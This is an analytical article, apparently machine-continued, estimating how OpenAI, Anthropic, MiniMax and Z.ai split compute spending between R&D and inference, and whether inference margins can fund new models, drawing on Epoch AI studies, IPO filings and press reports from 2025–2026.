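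In the table, the final runs of the two Chinese companies are Epoch AI's percentages applied to the R&D compute in the same row:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Of which final runs | Inference | Inference ÷ final runs | Inference as share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $0.48 billion | $1.8 billion | 3.8 | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | unknown | $2.7 billion | unknown | 40% |
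| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $32 million | $38 million | 1.2 | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $23 million | $9 million | 0.4 | 5% |

The Z.ai row is the least reliable. Epoch AI's other study puts the company's spending on R&D compute at $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025, which would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024. Either spending rose more than fivefold between that half-year and the next, or the two studies count different things.

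None of the four companies spent more on inference than on R&D compute in these periods, and none came anywhere near 90%.

### What this does to the equal-spending argument

In 2024, OpenAI spent almost four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but 36% as much as on all R&D compute. Whether it spent more on inference than on training therefore depends on what counts as training.

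Epoch AI's argument that training and inference should get about equal compute depends on what a developer gives up to save 1% of its inference compute, so it doesn't settle whether to compare inference with final training runs or with all R&D. If OpenAI could have enlarged its final runs without doing more experiments, only the $0.48 billion for those runs counts. Training then got 21% and inference 79%, which would have been the cheapest split only if 1% more training saved about 0.27% of inference. If experiments have to grow along with the final run, all $5 billion of R&D compute counts. R&D then got 74% and inference 26%, and for that split to be the cheapest, 1% more R&D would have had to save 2.8% of inference. The truth is probably in between, because a larger run needs more preparation, but many experiments test ideas unrelated to its size.

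The split between R&D and inference depends just as much on timing. OpenAI's R&D in 2024 was largely for models that people used in 2025, when it spent around $8.8 billion on inference. Measured against the 2025 inference spending, the $5 billion for R&D is 36% of the total rather than 74%.

In each of these splits, spending on training and spending on inference are within a factor of four of each other, which is consistent with the weak form of the prediction, that neither is negligible. The stronger form, that spending should be split about evenly, is hard to test because training's share ranges from 21% to 74% across the same accounts.

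These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. OpenAI spent about four times as much on inference as on final training runs, but if a FLOP costs twice as much in inference, then inference used only about twice as many FLOP. Epoch AI notes that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs and after failures, so final runs make up a larger share of R&D in FLOP than in dollars.

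### Spending since then

OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and its president has testified that it would spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI.

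Inference has taken a growing part of OpenAI's bill. Its share rose from 26% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, when it took $8.8 billion of the $16.3 billion. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates, which put the 2025 split at about even, also give the capacity that five developers used at the end of that year, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
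| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI gives a split by use only for OpenAI. Nobody has published one for the labs inside Google and Meta, and even their totals are uncertain because the parent companies also use the same chips for cloud customers and advertising.

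Differences in spending don't always match differences in capacity. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in a memo that Anthropic had about 74% as much data-centre power as OpenAI at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many chips designed by Amazon and Google, which may be cheaper to rent. The 74% figure is also a competitor's estimate.

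Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026 and amended in November, covers far more spending than the two Hong Kong prospectuses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports a single total for the first half of the year, but Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that this total includes training new models as well as serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the filing also omits the number of tokens Anthropic processed and the cost per token, which together would be enough to calculate its inference spending.

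Anthropic's margin may offer a way to estimate how its compute spending divides between inference and R&D. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, attributes a margin of 85% to the company. If that is the share of its $11.6 billion second-quarter revenue left after paying for inference, then inference cost about $1.7 billion. That is 31% of the quarter's $5.6 billion compute bill, which leaves 69% for R&D. The estimate depends on that assumption. If the margin leaves out free users, for instance, the estimate misses part of the spending on inference.

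Anthropic's recent bills are also a poor measure of how much computing it did. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, priced well above its long-term contracts. If that capacity cost 50% more per chip-hour, all of the quarter's computing would have cost about $8.1 billion at long-term prices. The bill rose 77% from the second quarter, but the amount of computing would have risen only about 46%. The accounting is also changing, because Anthropic has signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with Broadcom and will record their cost more like an investment in equipment than a payment for services.

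### Free users, cloud partners and researchers

Even complete accounts would leave some compute that could go under either heading, or under neither.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it to serve paying users and the rest to serve people who use ChatGPT for free. Both parts count as inference in an estimate of FLOP because the work is the same. An accountant can reasonably treat the spending on free users as advertising, and OpenAI seems to have done so for at least part of 2025. Counting only paying users lowers inference from 54% to 28% of OpenAI's compute spending and raises the gross margin from 33% to 66%, even though the chips do the same work.

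OpenAI's accounts leave out the inference compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products and on its own machines. In May 2026 Epoch AI guessed that including it would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%. Adding 25% would raise inference from 26% to 41% of the total in 2024, and from 54% to 63% in 2025.

Anthropic, by contrast, records all the revenue when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, pays for the compute and gives the partner a share of the proceeds. Its totals therefore include this inference, and comparing the two companies without an adjustment makes OpenAI look more focused on research than it is. The difference is becoming more important, since cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from perhaps 20–25% in 2025. The partners' share, about $360 million in 2025, could also distort that year's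 estimate of Anthropic's spending on inference compute. If the 40% gross margin already deducts that share, the spending was nearer $2.3 billion than $2.7 billion.

Then there are the developers' own staff, who use coding agents all day. A chip running such an agent does exactly what it does for a customer, but the purpose is R&D. No developer has published how much compute this takes. It is probably still small as long as people direct the agents. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025. If each used $300 of tokens every working day, the limit Apple reportedly sets for some engineers, the total would be

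4,000 × $300 × 250 days = $300 million a year,

or 0.6% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, and that is at public prices. Agents that work on their own could change this, because their number doesn't depend on the number of staff. An effort like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, at about $5 million, would come to $260 million a year if a developer ran one every week, and nothing stops it from running a hundred at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI systems that improve their successors as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If that plan works, a growing part of R&D will consist of inference, and "training versus inference" will be a bad description of what a developer buys.

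When estimating FLOP, it makes sense to classify compute by operation, so a forward pass that changes no weights counts as inference regardless of who requested it. The purpose of a forward pass matters more in questions about money, because customers pay for some passes and investors pay for the others.

### Whether inference can pay for the next model

A developer that charges more for inference than the inference costs to run can spend the difference on training. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have argued that the difference covers each model's development cost, and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more to develop.

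The argument's arithmetic is correct. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a model, and the model earns $2 billion the next year after inference costs. In that same year, the company spends $4 billion developing the successor. The first model has earned twice what it cost to develop, but the company reports a $2 billion loss for the year.

Sevilla and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 fitted this description. They couldn't separate its revenue from that of OpenAI's other products, so they counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. They published the analysis in January 2026 and revised it in March, with a higher estimate for inference and without free users' compute in the marketing costs. The revised figures are:

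| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference compute, including free users | $4 billion |
| Staff not working on R&D | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |
| R&D in the four months before release | $5 billion |

Subtracting inference costs from revenue leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of around 30%. Other running costs use up nearly all of it. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under their agreement, which would turn break-even into a loss. Even by gross profit, the most generous measure, GPT-5 earned about $2 billion, compared with $5 billion spent on R&D.

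The $5 billion is the weakest input. It is what OpenAI spent on R&D, including salaries, between the release of its previous reasoning model, o3, in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. Some of that work will benefit later models, and GPT-5 also drew on work from before April. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clean way to assign R&D to one model.

The result does show how much a model's useful life matters. At $0.5 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to recover $5 billion, but its useful life was only four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. To recover the $5 billion in four months, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of about 83%. Anthropic's customers switch to new models just as quickly. According to Lorica, models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of the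 company's third-quarter revenue.

OpenAI's full accounts for 2025 became public through a leak. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Investors, rather than customers, paid for most of the company's R&D that year.

Anthropic's accounts for 2026 are much more favourable. The compute figures below are recalculated from the half-year total and the reported growth rates:

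| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute, all uses | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.73 | −$0.57 billion |

In early 2025, revenue was only about 40 cents per dollar spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered inference, staff and the training of models it had not yet released. This is a stricter test than the one Altman and Amodei propose, because it compares current revenue with the cost of training future models. The third-quarter loss included a one-off charge of $2 billion for shares that matched employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the quarter would also have been profitable, despite the expensive short-term compute.

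The sceptical case is about how much developers have committed to spend. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts detailed in the original filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time. Better open-weight models also push prices down, and a developer that cuts R&D to save money soon has only old models to sell.

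The first year's commitments look manageable. At the third quarter's ratio of $1.73 of revenue per dollar of compute, $70 billion of compute corresponds to about $121 billion of revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $68 billion in that quarter, up 47% in three months. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring it above $121 billion, and the company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June to cover a delay.

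Whether spending in the years after that pays off depends on demand. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Some lenders have shared the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres, much of it arranged before revenue rose sharply. OpenAI is more exposed. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put its revenue at just over $40 billion a year in August 2026, less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute alone.
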